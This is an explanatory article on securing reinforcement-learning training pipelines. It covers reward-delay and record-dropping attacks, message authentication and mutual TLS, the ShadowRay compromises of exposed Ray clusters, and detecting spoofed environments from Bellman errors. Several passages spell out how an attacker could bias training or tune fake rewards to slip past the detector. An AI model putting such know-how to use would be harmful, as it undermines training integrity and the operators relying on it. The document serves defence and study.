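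An attacker could still try the random or constant delays that ruined learning in the experiments, even if the link is encrypted. The delays would work only if rewards travel separately from observations, the learner continues without waiting for each reward, and it matches rewards to steps by arrival time. If rewards and observations are delayed together, they stay correctly paired.

If the link is authenticated but not encrypted, the hand-written rule for targeted attacks might work too. Instead of reading the learner's Q-values, the attacker could look at the action it sends, which is the one with the highest Q-value except when the learner explores. He could train his own network on the same task to recognise the target states. Sarkar and colleagues didn't test an attacker with this more limited access.

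Labels on messages can fail if a program reuses them. In CoAP, the client attaches a token to each request, and the server repeats it in the response. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues describe an attacker who holds back an oven's reading of 225 °C until the client uses the same token to ask for the living room's temperature. The client then treats the reading as the room's temperature and concludes that the room is on fire. A learner that reused one token for all its reward requests would make the same kind of error. *RFC 9175 on Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP)* (RFC Editor, 2022) now forbids such insecure reuse.

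### Late rewards in asynchronous training

Later researchers don't appear to have repeated the experiment on policy-gradient methods or language models. The closest recent attack delays observations instead of rewards and targets a policy that has finished training. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, trained an attacker to decide when to replace a simulated car's camera image or other driving data with an older version. Against one driving policy, the attacker caused more than twice as many collisions as the strongest earlier attack, with 17.8% fewer attempts. They also note that the usual way of synchronising sensors compares only the reported time stamps and doesn't check whether the contents belong to the same moment.

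Language-model training now often runs asynchronously to save time. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), grading some answers while generating others cut the extra time required by a model-based grader from 79.9% to 43.5%.

These systems generally keep each score with its answer. In *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025), each task grades its own rollout before putting it in the training queue. The documentation for verl-omni's *Async Reward for Diffusion Training* describes a separate task for every sample. *Think Before You Score* (2026) describes a reward server for image generation, with a trainer that collects all rewards before calculating an update. In designs like these, a delayed score should delay training rather than be credited to the wrong answer, though none of these sources tests the design against an attacker.

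Delayed rewards can mislead a learner that continues without them, even if they are correctly labelled. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) analyses a learner that can't distinguish a reward of 0 from one that hasn't arrived. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1.0 and B always gives 0.8, but 30% of A's rewards haven't arrived yet. A's average reward then appears to be only 0.7, so the learner prefers B. A learner that waits recovers once the rewards arrive, but an attacker can keep delaying new ones.

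Theoretical results are more reassuring about accidental delays. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (2017) shows that when rewards arrive late, added together and without labels showing which action earned them, the learner loses essentially no extra reward in the long run, provided it knows the average delay or a limit on it. The result covers tasks with a single state and random delays, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses which rewards to delay after seeing them.

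Delaying whole rollouts causes a different problem, because the policy changes in the meantime. *GAC* (2026) reports that asynchronous training of language models collapses much more easily than synchronous training, even with no attacker. *DORA* (2026) limits how many versions old a rollout's policy may be. With a limit of two, a rollout from version 10 can't contribute to an update of version 13, so the system has to either wait for it before moving to version 13 or discard it.

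If a trainer discards late rollouts, an attacker could influence which ones the learner sees by delaying some of them. Message lengths remain visible despite encryption, so the attacker could hold back only the longest answers until they expired. The learner would then train mostly on short answers, all with correct rewards. This attack seems to be untested, and it would fail against a trainer that waits for every rollout.

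## Authenticating messages, and the exposed Ray clusters

An attacker on a network link succeeds when the learner accepts a forged, altered or moved message. A range check catches only messages with out-of-range values. A message authentication code catches far more, as long as it covers enough information to show where each reward belongs.

### How an authentication code works

The sender and the receiver share a secret key, a string of random bytes that they agreed on in advance. Suppose an environment sends a reward to the learner:

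1. The environment feeds the key and the message into a function that produces a short tag.
2. It sends the message and the tag, but not the key.
3. The learner calculates the tag again from its own copy of the key and the message that arrived.
4. If the two tags differ, the learner rejects the message.

A common choice for this function is HMAC-SHA-256. It relies on SHA-256, a hash function that turns data of any length into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. If H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings, the tag is

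tag = H(k₁ ‖ H(k₂ ‖ message))

where k₁ and k₂ are two strings that both sides derive from the key. The inner hash alone would not be safe. SHA-256 works through its input block by block, and its output is its internal state after the last block. An attacker who saw H(k₂ ‖ message) could continue the calculation and get a valid tag for the same message with extra data at the end, such as a batch with more transitions. The outer hash hides the inner result and so prevents this.

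Encrypted messages still need a tag. Some ciphers combine each bit of the message with a secret, random-looking bit, so if an attacker inverts an encrypted bit, the same bit of the decrypted message changes. Computers usually store the sign of a number in a single bit, so an attacker who knew its position could turn a reward of +1 into −1 without being able to read the message.

Anyone who holds the key can also create tags. If every machine in a cluster uses the same key, one worker can forge messages from all the others, so each worker needs its own key. Digital signatures avoid the shared secret, because the sender signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. However, signatures take longer to compute than tags.

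### Mutual TLS, step by step

TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, sets up fresh keys for each connection. In mutual TLS, both sides prove who they are. Each endpoint has a private key and a certificate, which is a statement that links the endpoint's name to its public key. A certificate authority that both sides trust has signed the certificate. In the current version, TLS 1.3, a worker connects to the learner as follows:

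1. The worker sends a random number and its public half of a key exchange.
2. The learner replies with its own. Each side combines its private half with the other's public half, and both arrive at the same secret. A listener who has seen only the public halves can't feasibly calculate it.
3. The learner sends its certificate and a signature, made with its private key, over everything the two sides have exchanged so far.
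4. The worker checks that the authority signed the certificate, that the name is the learner's and that the signature is correct.
5. The worker sends its own certificate and signature, and the learner makes the same checks.
6. Both sides derive keys from the shared secret and use them to encrypt and authenticate everything that follows.

A man in the middle would have to run a separate exchange with each side. The two exchanges would contain different public halves, so the learner's signature from one would be invalid in the other, and he couldn't produce a new one without the learner's private key. Web shops usually omit step 5.

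TLS also numbers the messages in each direction and authenticates each number along with its message, so a recorded message fails authentication if an attacker resends it on the same connection. An optional fast-start mode does not protect the first data a client sends against replay, so a training system should leave that mode off.

TLS protects data only until the connection ends, which may be at a gateway or at a queue that holds the rollouts for minutes before the learner reads them. It doesn't prevent a worker that reconnects after a failure from sending the same batch twice over two valid connections, or the learner's own program from matching a reward to the wrong step. A tag on each record can cover these cases because it stays with the data until the learner uses it.

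### A signed transition record

The design below is hypothetical. Each worker has its own remote environment, and the worker, the environment and the learner share a key that no other worker has. With each action, the worker sends the policy version and identifiers for the run, worker, episode and step. The environment executes the action, fills in the remaining fields and adds the tag.

| Field | Bytes | What the receiver checks | What the check exposes |
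|---|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | 16 | It belongs to the current run | A record spliced in from another run |
| Worker identifier | 4 | It belongs to the key behind the tag | One worker posing as another |
| Episode number | 8 | The learner has not yet accepted this episode and step | A replayed record |
| Step number | 4 | It follows the previous step | Missing or reordered records, and rewards credited to the wrong step |
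| Policy version | 4 | It is recent enough | Old experience passed off as new |
| Observation hash | 32 | It matches the observation that arrived | A swapped image or an added trigger |
| Executed action | 4 | It equals the action the policy chose | A substituted action |
| Reward | 4 | It lies within the known range | An impossible reward |
| Tag | 32 | It matches the recalculated tag | A change to any field |

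A single tag has to cover all the fields. If the reward and the step number had separate tags, an attacker could pair a genuine reward with a genuine step number from a different message, much as the delay attacks did. With a single tag, the +1 from step 2 in the earlier lane-keeping example would arrive labeled "step 2", so the learner could not credit it to the mistake at step 3.

The fields also need fixed lengths. If the environment just joined the digits, episode 1, step 23 and episode 12, step 3 would both become "123". The same tag would then be valid for both, so the attacker could present the message as belonging to either step.

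The observation hash covers only the observation before the action. The next record contains the hash of the observation after the action, except at the end of an episode, where the last record needs a second hash. If workers shrink or filter images before storing them, the learner can't check the hash against the stored version, only against the original image. The workers could check the original and add a new tag to the processed version, but then the learner has to trust them for this step.

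Recording the executed action reveals a substitution but doesn't prevent it. If an attacker changes "open the valve" to "shut the valve", the environment shuts the valve and reports that it did. The learner can discard the transition, but the plant has already executed the wrong command. To prevent this, the worker has to tag the command as well, and the environment has to check the tag before acting. The worker also has to check each observation before the policy responds to it. A check at the learner would keep a false observation out of the training data but would come too late to stop the policy from acting on it.

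The cost is small. At 10,000 transitions a second, the tags add

32 bytes × 10,000 = 320,000 bytes, or 0.32 MB, a second

The tags would take up about 0.026% of a 10-gigabit link, which carries 1,250 MB a second. The full record is 108 bytes, which comes to 1.08 MB a second at 10,000 records a second. An 84 × 84-pixel grey image, a common format for Atari games, takes 7,056 bytes, so 10,000 of them take about 71 MB. The full record therefore adds about 1.5% to the images, and some of its fields would be in the message anyway.

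Workers that send transitions in batches could use one tag per batch. With 500 transitions in each batch, the tags would add only 640 bytes a second, but nobody could check a single transition without the rest of its batch. For language models, one record per graded answer would usually be enough, and the record is much shorter than the answer.

Managing the keys is harder. Operators have to create them, distribute them to machines that join and leave the cluster, and replace them after a break-in. Many avoid this work by keeping the whole cluster on a private network and trusting every machine in it.

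### Ray's trusted network

Ray, an open-source framework for running a program across many machines, relies on this kind of trust. The company Anyscale maintains it, and researchers use it to distribute reinforcement learning and other work. Users submit code as jobs, which Ray runs on the cluster, so anyone who can submit a job can run any code there.

In *Security*, the page on Ray's security model, the developers acknowledge that Ray doesn't distinguish a tuning experiment from malicious software, and that operators have to provide isolation outside the cluster. Ray also doesn't isolate jobs on the same cluster from one another, so the developers advise using separate clusters for work that needs isolation.

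Ray's machines also exchange Python objects in a format that can run code when the receiver unpacks it. On an unencrypted link, an attacker who can alter these messages may be able to take over the receiving machine and do much more than change a reward. For the same reason, a program that tags its records has to check each tag before unpacking the record.

In late 2023, three groups of security researchers reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that Ray accepted jobs without checking who had sent them. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, marks it as "disputed" and includes Anyscale's reply that the report is irrelevant because Ray is meant only for strictly controlled networks.

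Anyscale had a reasonable argument, since running other people's code is Ray's purpose. But the design was safe only if operators knew about the condition and met it, and many did neither. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild*, published in March 2024, reports that some deployment guides told users to expose Ray's control panel on every network interface. Industry experts the researchers consulted did not know the panel accepted jobs. The "disputed" label also made the flaw harder to detect, because many security scanners ignore disputed flaws.

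### What the ShadowRay attackers took

Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, named the attacks it found ShadowRay. Its 2024 report describes hundreds of compromised clusters, most of which attackers had already used to mine cryptocurrency or set up lasting remote access. The oldest evidence dated from 5 September 2023, before the flaw had a public record.

On the compromised machines, the researchers also found passwords for production databases, keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for services including OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some tokens for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, would have let an attacker replace the models in an account. People who downloaded those models could then have received a tampered version, even if the original training had been sound.

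In its response, *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, Anyscale described the affected clusters as misconfigured and released a tool that tests whether outsiders can connect to a cluster. A cluster that passes the test could still be exposed, because a firewall may route outside traffic to Ray in a way the test misses.

The problem grew over the following year and a half. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. They confirmed only a portion of these as vulnerable or compromised, and the total includes decoys run by security researchers. The new attackers used Ray's own scheduler to spread their software to every machine in a cluster, and used the captured clusters to find more victims and flood other sites with traffic. One server gave access to 240 GB of compressed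 source code, models and datasets.

Neither Oligo Security's 2024 report nor MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, describes a changed reward, action or observation. Oligo warned that attackers could infect models during training but gave no case of this. *ShadowRay* mentions only computing resources and sensitive data, and it isn't independent evidence because it relies on Oligo's report.

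Tampering may have occurred even though no case was reported. The researchers worked largely from job histories, running processes and mining pool records. A miner that uses most of a cluster's processors is easy to see in this evidence, but a changed line in a reward function could look like ordinary development work. Still, money is probably the better explanation for most of these break-ins, because mining pays immediately and works on any cluster, while planting a behaviour requires understanding the particular training task.

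Lumelsky and Elbaz found that rival groups of attackers competed for processors and often terminated legitimate workloads. On a training cluster, this would stop a worker from sending its rollouts, so the learner would lose data even though the attackers had no interest in what it was learning.

An attacker who can run code on a worker does not need to intercept network traffic. He can edit the reward function, change stored transitions or replace the library that handles them. He may also be able to read the worker's secret key, which would let him attach valid tags to altered records.

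### Authentication in newer versions of Ray

Open-source Ray didn't enforce any authentication on its control panel or programming interfaces until November 2025, as Saglam (2025) acknowledged on Anyscale's behalf in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. Version 2.52.0 introduced a token, a secret string that all machines in a cluster share. The receiving program rejects any request with a missing or incorrect token.

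The announcement described tokens as "opt-out", but operators in fact had to switch them on. Another public database lists this choice as a critical flaw of its own, in OSV's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). The default has since changed in stages:

- In version 2.59, according to the Ray documentation, a cluster that a program starts on a single machine uses a token automatically. An operator who sets up a cluster of several machines still has to create and distribute one. If the main machine has no token, Ray prints a warning and starts without authentication.
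- From version 2.61, the Ray documentation makes tokens the default for every cluster. The main machine refuses to start without one unless the operator has explicitly disabled authentication, and a worker with the wrong token can't join.

Tokens also help on private networks. Attackers exploited another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which let a script on a web page reach Ray through the visitor's browser. The browser is inside the private network, so a firewall at the edge doesn't stop the attack. Anyscale's *Ray CVE-2025-62593 KEV* recommends tokens against this kind of attack because the script can't read or guess the token.

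But a token of this kind is the same string in every request, whereas a message authentication code depends on the message's contents. If an attacker on an unencrypted link changes a reward from +1 to −1 and leaves the token alone, the receiver still accepts the message because the token is valid. The attacker can also copy the token and send his own requests. With an authentication code, he would need a new tag for the altered reward, and the key for making one is never sent over the network.

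Ray can encrypt and authenticate the traffic between its machines with mutual TLS, but this is off by default, according to the Ray documentation on configuration. To use it, the operator must give every machine a private key, a certificate and the certificate authority's certificate. Encryption slows Ray down, especially for small workloads. The developers don't give a figure because the slowdown depends on the workload.

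Ray's *TLS Authentication*, a guide for clusters on the management software Kubernetes, includes a simple test of step 4 in the TLS exchange. A worker can connect to the main machine using a name listed in that machine's certificate, but the connection fails if the worker uses a name for the same machine that the certificate doesn't list.

In the guide's sample configuration, each machine uses the authority's private key to make its own certificate. This is convenient for a demonstration, but anyone who steals the key can issue a certificate for any machine in the cluster. The developers warn users not to store the key this way in production.

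The TLS setting covers gRPC, the protocol that carries most of the traffic inside a Ray cluster. The control panel uses HTTP instead, so turning on this setting alone would probably not have stopped the ShadowRay attackers. Tokens and TLS therefore protect against different attacks:

| Attack | Token without encryption | TLS on gRPC without a token |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a job through the control panel's interface | Stopped, unless the attacker has copied the token | Probably not stopped |
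| Read rewards sent over gRPC | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Alter rewards sent over gRPC | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Run harmful code as a legitimate user | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Everyone shares the token, so it doesn't identify individual users. The Ray documentation describes an alternative for Kubernetes in which an administrator grants each user access to a particular cluster and can withdraw one person's access without changing a secret for everyone else. This still doesn't restrict what a permitted user's code does.

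### Rewards that travel outside Ray

OpenRLHF, an open-source framework for training language models, runs on Ray, so an outsider who can submit jobs to its cluster can interfere with the training. OpenRLHF can also get scores from a reward model on another server. Ray's token and TLS setting protect only Ray's own connections, so the operator has to secure the link to that server separately.

The same applies to the HTTP services in systems such as ProRL Agent and GLM-5. Plain HTTP doesn't encrypt or authenticate messages. With HTTPS, which is HTTP over TLS, the client normally checks the server's certificate, but the server doesn't check the client's.

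This one-sided check is enough when the important training data comes from the server, but not when it comes from the client. When a worker requests a score from a reward server, the worker has verified the source of the score. An outsider could still submit answers for grading, which might tie up the server or help him study the grader, but he couldn't change the worker's scores. When a worker uploads rollouts to the learner, the learner is the server, so it has to verify the worker with a client certificate, a token sent over the encrypted connection, or tags on the records.

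Engineers can also leave a gap when they extend a protected system. According to *Token Authentication*, Ray's design description for developers, new gRPC services get the token check automatically if they use Ray's standard components, but programmers have to add it to new HTTP services by hand. If someone adds an HTTP reward server to Ray without the check, it could accept requests from anyone, even on a cluster that otherwise requires a token.

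### Missing records, stolen keys and false data

An attacker who can't forge records can still drop them. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, and the attacker removes 40% of the records with a reward of 1. Out of every 100 trials, the learner then receives 30 ones and 50 zeros, so the average reward appears to be 30/80 = 0.375 instead of 0.5. An alternative action with an average reward of 0.45 would now look better, even though every record that arrived has a valid tag.

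Encryption makes it harder for the attacker to choose which records to drop, as it does for delayed rewards. The learner can also tell from the step numbers that 20 of every 100 records are missing. It can't detect records missing from the end of an episode this way unless the last record carries an end marker. The learner can't restore the missing data, so it can either wait, which lets the attacker halt the training, or continue with a biased sample.

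An attacker who copies a key can use it from another machine, so removing his software from the cluster doesn't end the attack. The ShadowRay attackers had access to credentials in environment variables and configuration files, and a key for record tags stored there would be just as easy to steal. Ray's tokens don't expire automatically and stay the same for as long as a cluster runs. Certificates that last only a few hours would limit how long a stolen private key remains useful. Special hardware can prevent anyone from copying a key, but an attacker who controls the machine can still have the hardware sign whatever he likes.

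If each worker has its own key and each record identifies its worker, operators who learn which key was stolen and when can discard that worker's later records and return to a policy from before the theft. The date may be hard to establish, though. The oldest evidence of ShadowRay was already more than six months old when Oligo Security published its report.

Finally, authentication can't stop a dishonest worker from signing invented rewards, or an uncompromised machine from signing false data. In the bioreactor, someone could warm a temperature sensor by hand, and the sensor would correctly sign a reading that misrepresents the vat's temperature. Some systems require workers to prove that they ran the right model, but a worker that did so can still receive a false reward from a dishonest environment.

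## Detecting a spoofed environment from Bellman errors

A well-trained learner may detect false readings, even ones with valid tags, by checking whether its actions turn out, on average, as well as its Q-values predict.

Rani and Franceschetti built a detector on this idea in *Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and extended it in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their attacker first watches a working control loop without interfering, to learn how the system responds to actions. He then cuts the learner off from the real system and sends it invented states that respond to its actions, while he steers the real system himself, perhaps to destroy it. He doesn't need to teach the learner anything, so he can attack long after training has ended.

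### Replay attacks and watermarks

In a simpler attack of this kind, the attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and plays them back while controlling the plant. The Stuxnet malware, which attacked an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, hid its activity this way. Such a replay attack requires no knowledge of the system, but the recording doesn't respond to the current commands.

Engineers exploit this with a watermark, a small, secret random signal that the controller adds to its commands. Suppose a controller randomly raises or lowers a heater's power by one percentage point at each step, which changes the next temperature reading by 0.1 °C in the same direction. The controller multiplies each reading's deviation from the expected temperature by +1 if it raised the power and by −1 if it lowered it. The average of these products approaches 0.1 °C if the readings are genuine,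 but 0 °C if they are a recording, because the recorded temperatures responded to an older watermark. If other disturbances are typically about 0.5 °C, averaging 400 readings reduces the random error to about 0.025 °C, which is small enough to tell the two cases apart.

A stronger watermark makes a replay easier to detect but disturbs the plant more. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, gave an algorithm that finds the best compromise for a linear system while still estimating the system's parameters. In linear systems, engineers can calculate exactly how a random watermark changes the statistics under a replay. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) points out that these methods don't carry over easily to nonlinear systems.

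Camera images are harder still, because nobody has a formula for how an image should change after a command. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to predict this change in a compressed version of the image. Their system guides a robot arm near a person. A second learned policy adjusts the watermark's strength. If evidence of a replay persists, the system brings the arm to a stop without using the camera.

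These methods rely on the attacker not seeing the watermark. An attacker who can read the commands the plant receives and knows how the plant responds can calculate readings that contain the right response. *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) therefore studies an attacker who can read everything but has to learn the plant's behaviour by watching.

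| Attack | Attacker's knowledge of the system | Source of the false readings | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | none needed | a recording | a secret watermark |
| Statistical duplicate | complete | an exact simulation | a watermark, if he can't read the commands |
| Learning-based | whatever he has learned by watching | a simulation with an estimated model | a check that exposes his modelling errors |

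In the simplest plant that Khojasteh and colleagues consider, the next reading equals a times the current reading, plus the command, plus random noise. The attacker doesn't know the number a and simulates the plant with an estimate â. The controller knows a, so it can subtract the reading it expects from the one it receives. During an attack, the remainder is the noise plus (â − a) times the current reading, and this extra term makes the remainder vary more than the noise alone would. The extra term shrinks as the attacker's estimate improves. The controller can also add a signal to its commands that makes the number a harder to estimate. Unlike a watermark, this signal doesn't have to be hidden from the attacker.

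*Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a follow-up on linear plants, shows that for a given level of confidence, doubling the time an attacker wants to stay hidden also doubles the minimum time the attacker must spend watching.

### How the detector works

The controllers in that work know their plant exactly. A Q-learning program doesn't have an equation for its environment, only a table of Q-values. But the table contains indirect information about the environment, because each Q-value depends on where an action usually leads. The detector of Rani and Franceschetti uses it as follows:

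1. The learner finishes training and keeps its Q-values fixed.
2. After every later transition, it calculates the Bellman error and adds it to a running total for that state and action.
3. It divides each total by the number of visits to that state-action pair, and discards pairs with too few visits.
4. It raises an alarm if the absolute value of any remaining average exceeds (1 + γ)ε, where ε is an upper bound on the error in any Q-value.

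The averaging is necessary because individual Bellman errors vary a lot even when nothing is wrong. Suppose that in one state of a bioreactor, switching on the heater brings the vat to a good temperature 80% of the time and leaves it cold 20% of the time. The good outcome gives a reward of 1 and a next state worth 1.5, and the cold outcome gives a reward of 0 and a next state worth 0.5. With γ = 0.4, the two outcomes are worth 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.6 and 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The correct Q-value is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.32.

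A learner with this value records a Bellman error of 0.28 after a good outcome and −1.12 after a cold one, and these average to zero. If Q-values can be wrong by up to 0.1, the alarm threshold is 1.4 × 0.1 = 0.14. Even with perfect Q-values, chance alone would push the average past the threshold 23% of the time after ten visits to this pair, and less than 1% of the time after 100. The operator has to decide how many visits to require, and a detector that watches many pairs needs more visits to each because any pair can cause a false alarm.

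### The two bounds

To see where the threshold comes from, let V(s′) be the highest correct Q-value in the next state s′, and let Q̂ and V̂ be the learner's estimates. When the environment is genuine, the reward plus γV(s′) averages exactly Q(s, a). After many visits, the average Bellman error therefore approaches

(Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a)) + γ × (average of V̂(s′) − V(s′))

The noise averages out, leaving only the learner's errors. Neither difference can exceed ε in size, so the average stays between −(1 + γ)ε and (1 + γ)ε.

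During an attack, the next states follow the attacker's model instead of the real system. This adds a term that Rani and Franceschetti call the value drift:

drift = (average of r + γV(s′) in the attacker's model) − (average of r + γV(s′) in the real system)

The learner's mistakes can cancel at most (1 + γ)ε of the drift. The size of the average Bellman error is therefore at least

|drift| − (1 + γ)ε

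The alarm is certain to sound, given enough visits, if this lower bound is above the threshold of (1 + γ)ε. That requires

|drift| > 2(1 + γ)ε

This information-advantage condition compares the attacker's error about the environment with the learner's error in its Q-values. With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the drift must exceed 0.28.

If the attacker in the bioreactor example believes that the heater works only 50% of the time, his invented outcomes are worth 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 on average. The drift is 0.9 − 1.32 = −0.42. Even if the learner's errors all help the attacker, the average Bellman error is at least 0.42 − 0.14 = 0.28 in size, twice the threshold. An error of 20 percentage points in the attacker's estimate would give a drift of 0.28 in size, so the learner can count on catching only errors larger than 20 points.

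The condition, which Rani and Franceschetti describe as necessary and sufficient, is necessary only for a guarantee that covers every possible pattern of errors in the Q-values. If the learner's Q-values are exact, a drift of 0.15 is enough to trigger the alarm.

The 2023 detector used a higher threshold, which depended on a lower estimate of the attacker's modelling error. A defender rarely knows how much an attacker has learned. The 2026 threshold depends only on γ and the learner's own accuracy, which makes the detector much more practical.

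### The smallest drift and the largest average

The full condition in the 2026 paper requires the *smallest* drift among all state-action pairs to exceed 2(1 + γ)ε, although the detector raises an alarm on the *largest* average. The condition is this strict because the guarantee covers any policy the learner might follow. A large drift does not help detection if the learner visits that pair too rarely to measure it. In the worst case, the learner keeps returning to the pair that the attacker models best, so only that pair's drift counts.

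For a learner that visits every state-action pair often, one drift above 0.28 would be enough. The 2023 paper took this approach and proved a lower bound only on the largest average. The newer condition is therefore very strict. If an action always has the same result in some state, an attacker who has seen it once can imitate it perfectly, so the smallest drift is zero and the guarantee no longer applies. The detector may still work, since the attacker could be wrong about other pairs.

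The learner's choice of actions also determines whether the detector can catch a replay. If the learner always chooses the same action in the same state, its actions will match those in the recording, and the transitions will look genuine. If it sometimes picks a random action, the recorded next state will usually have come from a different action. The average Bellman error for the random action then moves towards the difference between the two actions' Q-values. Exploration would therefore act as a kind of watermark if the actions differ enough in value.

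### Attacks that come and go

An attacker can make himself harder to detect by passing on genuine readings for part of the time. If he is active for a fraction ν of the time, the average Bellman error contains only ν times the drift, and the condition becomes

ν × |drift| > 2(1 + γ)ε

The guarantee covers an attacker who is active a quarter of the time only if the smallest drift exceeds 0.28/0.25 = 1.12. In the bioreactor example, the drift for the heater is at most 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, even if the attacker believes the heater never works. So the guarantee can't cover this attacker unless the learner first improves its Q-values.

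The proof assumes that the attacker falsifies the same fraction of visits to every state-action pair. An attacker could instead pass on genuine readings whenever the learner is in a state the attacker understands poorly. The relevant fraction is the share of visits to a given pair that the attacker falsifies, which could be far below the overall share.

An attack that starts late causes a similar problem. Rani and Franceschetti prove that a late start makes no difference in the long run, because the false readings eventually outweigh the genuine ones in the average. But this can take a while. With exact Q-values and a drift of −0.42, a third of the visits must be false before the average reaches the threshold. After 10,000 genuine visits, that takes 5,000 false ones. Operators could restart the averages regularly, but each average would then have more random variation.

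### How much training the learner needs

An attacker who observes the environment for longer makes smaller errors. In Rani and Franceschetti's model, the attacker estimates each transition probability by counting how often an outcome followed an action in a given state, and they prove that this method minimises the expected squared drift. To fake a next state, the attacker can pick at random from the recorded outcomes of the same action in the same state. This is still a kind of replay, but it responds to what the learner does.

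After n observations of the heater, his estimate of the 80% probability has a typical error of 0.4/√n, so the typical drift is 1.4 × 0.4/√n = 0.56/√n. After four observations, the typical drift is 0.28, the limit for a learner with ε = 0.1. After 100 observations, it is 0.056, and the learner would need Q-values accurate to within 0.02 to keep the advantage.

With an efficient algorithm, the error in the Q-values also shrinks as the inverse square root of the amount of training. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.02 takes about 25 times as much data, the same factor by which the attacker's observations have grown, from 4 to 100. The learner's training time must therefore grow in proportion to the attacker's observation time. A defender can keep the advantage by training for longer than any attacker could plausibly watch, but not permanently, because an attacker can keep watching after training stops.

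The constant of proportionality depends heavily on the discount factor. According to the 2026 paper, the required training time grows like

attacker's observation time × (1 + γ)² / (1 − γ)³

The fraction is about 9 for γ = 0.4 and 3,610 for γ = 0.9, so the learner with γ = 0.9 would need roughly 400 times as much training. This probably overstates the effect, because the calculation ignores that state values, and therefore the drift, tend to grow with γ.

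Rani and Franceschetti also claim that no detection algorithm can do better than linear growth. Their proof doesn't fully support this, because it assumes that every detector needs the same information-advantage condition as theirs. A learner that stored its training transitions could compare how often each next state occurs now with how often it occurred during training. This comparison doesn't use Q-values, so it could detect a false model even where all the next states are equally valuable and the drift is zero.

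### The random walk experiment

The 2023 paper contained no experiment. For the 2026 paper, Rani and Franceschetti simulated a walker on a row of 11 positions, numbered from −5 to 5. The walker can step left, stay or step right. It lands on the position it chose with probability 60%, one position to the left or right of it with probability 15% each, and two positions to the left or right with probability 5% each. The reward is 5 at the centre and falls by 1 with each position away from it, to 0 at the ends. The discount factor is 0.4.

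In a single demonstration, the learner trained with Q-learning for five episodes of 1,000 steps each, and the attacker watched one such episode. The largest average Bellman error stayed below the threshold without an attack and settled above it with one.

The researchers then varied both training lengths and ran 1,000 trials for each combination. The learner detected the attack more often the longer it had trained and less often the longer the attacker had watched. On a map of the results, a straight line separated the combinations with high detection rates from those with low ones, as the theory predicts. The map doesn't show how often the detector would raise false alarms at each setting.

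The walk also shows how strict the condition on the smallest drift is. Its two end positions are absorbing. If that means the walker can never leave them, an attacker who has seen each action there once knows the outcome for certain, and the smallest drift is zero. The detector succeeded anyway, presumably because the attacker made larger errors elsewhere.

A discount factor of 0.4 is unusually low, and the straight line might not appear at higher values with the same learner. The experiment uses a step size of 1/n for the nth update of a Q-value. In a task with one state, one action and a constant reward, each update then multiplies the remaining error by 1 − (1 − γ)/n, so after many updates the error shrinks roughly like n^−(1−γ). For γ = 0.4 this is n^−0.6, slightly faster than 1/√n. For γ = 0.9 it is n^−0.1, so halving the error requires multiplying the total number of updates by about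 1,000. The theorem on training time assumes a more efficient algorithm.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The learner must have acquired its Q-values before any tampering. If the attacker was already present during training and kept to consistent rules, the Q-values will fit his version of the environment, and his later readings will not set off the detector, though genuine readings might. For the same reason, a system that keeps learning in use must keep a separate, fixed copy of its Q-values for the detector. Otherwise, the detector's Q-values will gradually adapt to the false environment. *Adversarial Inception for Bounded Backdoor Poisoning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the Q-Incept paper, mentions several other detectors that also need a clean set of interactions.

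The learner also needs an estimate of ε, the error in its Q-values. An overestimate is safe but makes the detector less sensitive. Using 0.2 instead of 0.1, for example, doubles the drift needed for detection to 0.56. An underestimate can cause false alarms in normal operation. Rani and Franceschetti suggest bootstrap methods, in which the operator repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data and checks how much the results vary. Resampling can't reveal an error that all the samples share, such as a wrong value for a state that training rarely reached.

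The proofs assume that the attacker invents states and that each reward fits the transition the learner sees. If he can choose the rewards too, he may be able to hide the drift. In the bioreactor example, an attacker who thinks the heater works half of the time could report a reward of 0.84 instead of 0 whenever he reports a cold vat. The average outcome would then be worth 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × (0.84 + 0.2) = 1.32, exactly what the learner expects. To calculate this reward he would need the Q-values, which an attacker who has read all the training traffic can sometimes reconstruct. A learner that calculates its own rewards from the readings would prevent this.

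The method also needs few enough states that the learner visits the same ones repeatedly. The random walk has only 33 state-action pairs, so 3,300 evenly spread steps would visit each pair 100 times. If the states are camera images, they almost never repeat, and there is no reliable bound on the largest error in a neural network's Q-values. Rani and Franceschetti leave deep reinforcement learning to future work. Rani's master's thesis, *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection Of Man-In-The-Middle Attacks* (2023), extends the approach to linear systems, whose states are continuous.

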